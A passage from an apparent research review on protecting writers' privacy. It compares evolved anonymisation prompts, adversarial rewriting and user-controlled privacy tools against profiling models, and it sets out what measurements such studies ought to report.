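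Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, avoided weighting their aims against each other. Their program treats misleading the classifier, replacing few words and staying close in meaning as three separate aims. They had found that pursuing only the first on film reviews quickly increased the number of replaced words and reduced the similarity to the original. However, they still measure the second aim by counting words.

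### Prompts evolved for a stated target

Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, let the user state both aims at the start. One specification says what to hide and another says what to preserve, each with a way of measuring it. The system then looks for a good instruction to give a language model:

1. It starts with a one-line prompt that merely asks for an anonymised text.
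2. The model rewrites sample texts, and the system scores the results for privacy and utility.
3. The same model reads the scores and proposes a better prompt.
4. The system drops any prompt that another beats on both scores, and repeats until it has used 1,500 model calls.

The surviving prompts form a Pareto front, and each is ordinary text that a user can read, store or share.

The team tested this on five kinds of text, including court cases and medical exam questions. The results for the SynthPAI comments are the most relevant here. In the table, the privacy score is higher when a profiling model infers fewer traits, and word overlap measures how many words the new text shares with the original. The last column applies to the rows shown.

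| Method | Privacy score | Word overlap | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private paraphrase | 95.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Adversarial anonymisation, GPT-5 | 64.0 | 57.6 | Yes |
| Evolved prompt, Mistral Small | 38.7 | 77.4 | Yes |
| Adversarial anonymisation, Mistral Small | 35.3 | 67.6 | No |
| Evolved prompt, Qwen3 30B | 22.5 | 94.4 | Yes |
| Handwritten prompt, GPT-5 | 18.3 | 88.1 | No |
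| Software that masks personal details | 9.0 | 97.3 | Yes |

On Mistral, the evolved prompt beat adversarial anonymisation on both scores. On Qwen, it also beat a handwritten prompt run on GPT-5, a much stronger model. But no evolved prompt protected writers nearly as well as GPT-5 in the adversarial loop, which a writer with a lot to lose would probably prefer. That writer would first have to send the original text to the company that runs GPT-5, which Duan and colleagues call the privacy paradox. The top row is also on the front, although its output shares almost no words with the original.

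One comment shows why a larger change need not protect better. A bargain hunter mentioned cooking ahead on Sundays for "busy uni days", which revealed a university education. Qwen changed "uni days" to "weekdays" and almost nothing else, and the profiler no longer inferred the education. Gemma, another model, wrote "school days" and Mistral wrote "academic days". Neither change hid the education, even though Mistral reworded most of the comment and kept only about half of the word overlap with the original.

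During the search, the system averages the privacy and utility scores, giving them equal weight. Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet take unequal weights or a hard limit on risk. A user can only choose from the prompts that survive the search. On SynthPAI, the system measures utility by word overlap, which penalises a faithful paraphrase as heavily as a distortion. The search also needs 222 sample texts with known answers, which an organisation may have but a single writer won't, although the writer could use a prompt that someone else had evolved.

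### Showing the writer the options

Software can estimate the two probabilities in the cost formula, but only the writer knows the harms and the value of a joke. A tool can therefore show several candidate versions with their estimated effects and let the writer choose. It can leave out any version that is not on the Pareto front, such as the word swaps in the invented table.

Zhang and colleagues built a tool of this kind for chatbot prompts. The user drags a point across a panel with privacy on one axis and the quality of the chatbot's answer on the other, and the software replaces more or fewer personal details as the point moves. It highlights its changes, which the user can edit. In a test with 36 people, users were more satisfied with this tool than when software chose the balance for them, and they spent less time correcting the result by hand (an average of 11.5 seconds, compared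 with 31.7).

Their choices differed, as the formula would predict. Many changed the balance from one task to another, and five people removed everything personal for some tasks. Nobody ignored privacy altogether. However, participants did not think the tool protected them better than the alternatives. The curve on the panel comes from the average opinions in the survey, and no profiler tested the altered prompts. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such a control, but not that the displayed risk is accurate.

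Writers may also find a risk estimate hard to act on. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, 44 Reddit users reacted to designs that showed writers how identifiable a post made them. The users thought the estimates could make people more aware of the risk, but expected to need more context and help to interpret them and decide what to do. Showing an estimate beside each candidate wording would partly help, because the writer could compare versions without judging whether a 35% risk is high.

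The estimates come from a substitute profiler and may be far off for the real one. Displaying "25%" for a rewrite would suggest a precision that no study supports, and a range from several different profilers would be more honest. The effort of checking candidates also belongs in C. The person with 300 posts to write may be better served by a tool that interrupts only when a post contains something new and revealing than by one that offers three versions of every post.

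### What a study would have to report

A writer can use the cost formula only if studies supply its inputs. The first input is how well an edit protects against a profiler that adapts. In 2022, Zhai and colleagues criticised existing work on authorship obfuscation for not considering opponents who expect altered text. Considering such opponents can change which edit is better. Suppose the operator retrains the profiler on output from the tool that made the full rewrite, and the profiler's chance of being right rises from 0.25 to 0.45. At H = 100, the cost of the rewrite is now 49.8. The cost of generalising the clues is still 36.2 if retraining cannot recover the missing details, so generalising becomes the better choice.

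Studies also need to measure protection by how well a profiler still performs. Yang and colleagues report a privacy score of 94% on SynthPAI, while the evolved prompts by Loiseau and colleagues score between 22.5% and 38.7% on the same collection. Yang's score is the share of marked sensitive phrases that no longer appear in the text, whereas Loiseau's depends on whether a model can still infer the trait. Replacing "uni days" with "academic days" would probably count as a success by Yang's measure, but it failed by Loiseau's.

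Detectability needs a separate figure for each observer, along with the rate at which that observer suspects unaltered text. Unlike a single naturalness score, separate figures let the person writing to a chatbot ignore the figures for human readers, and let the person with the complaint ignore those for software if only colleagues will see the complaint.

The most useful measures of an alteration's burden on writers would be how often they agree to post altered versions of their own texts and how long they take to decide.

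Finally, a study should give the size of the change in a stated unit, such as the share of words replaced, and repeat the other measurements at several sizes. Writers could then see how much protection the next edit would add and stop when it is no longer worthwhile, whereas results at a single size only let them accept or reject the method.
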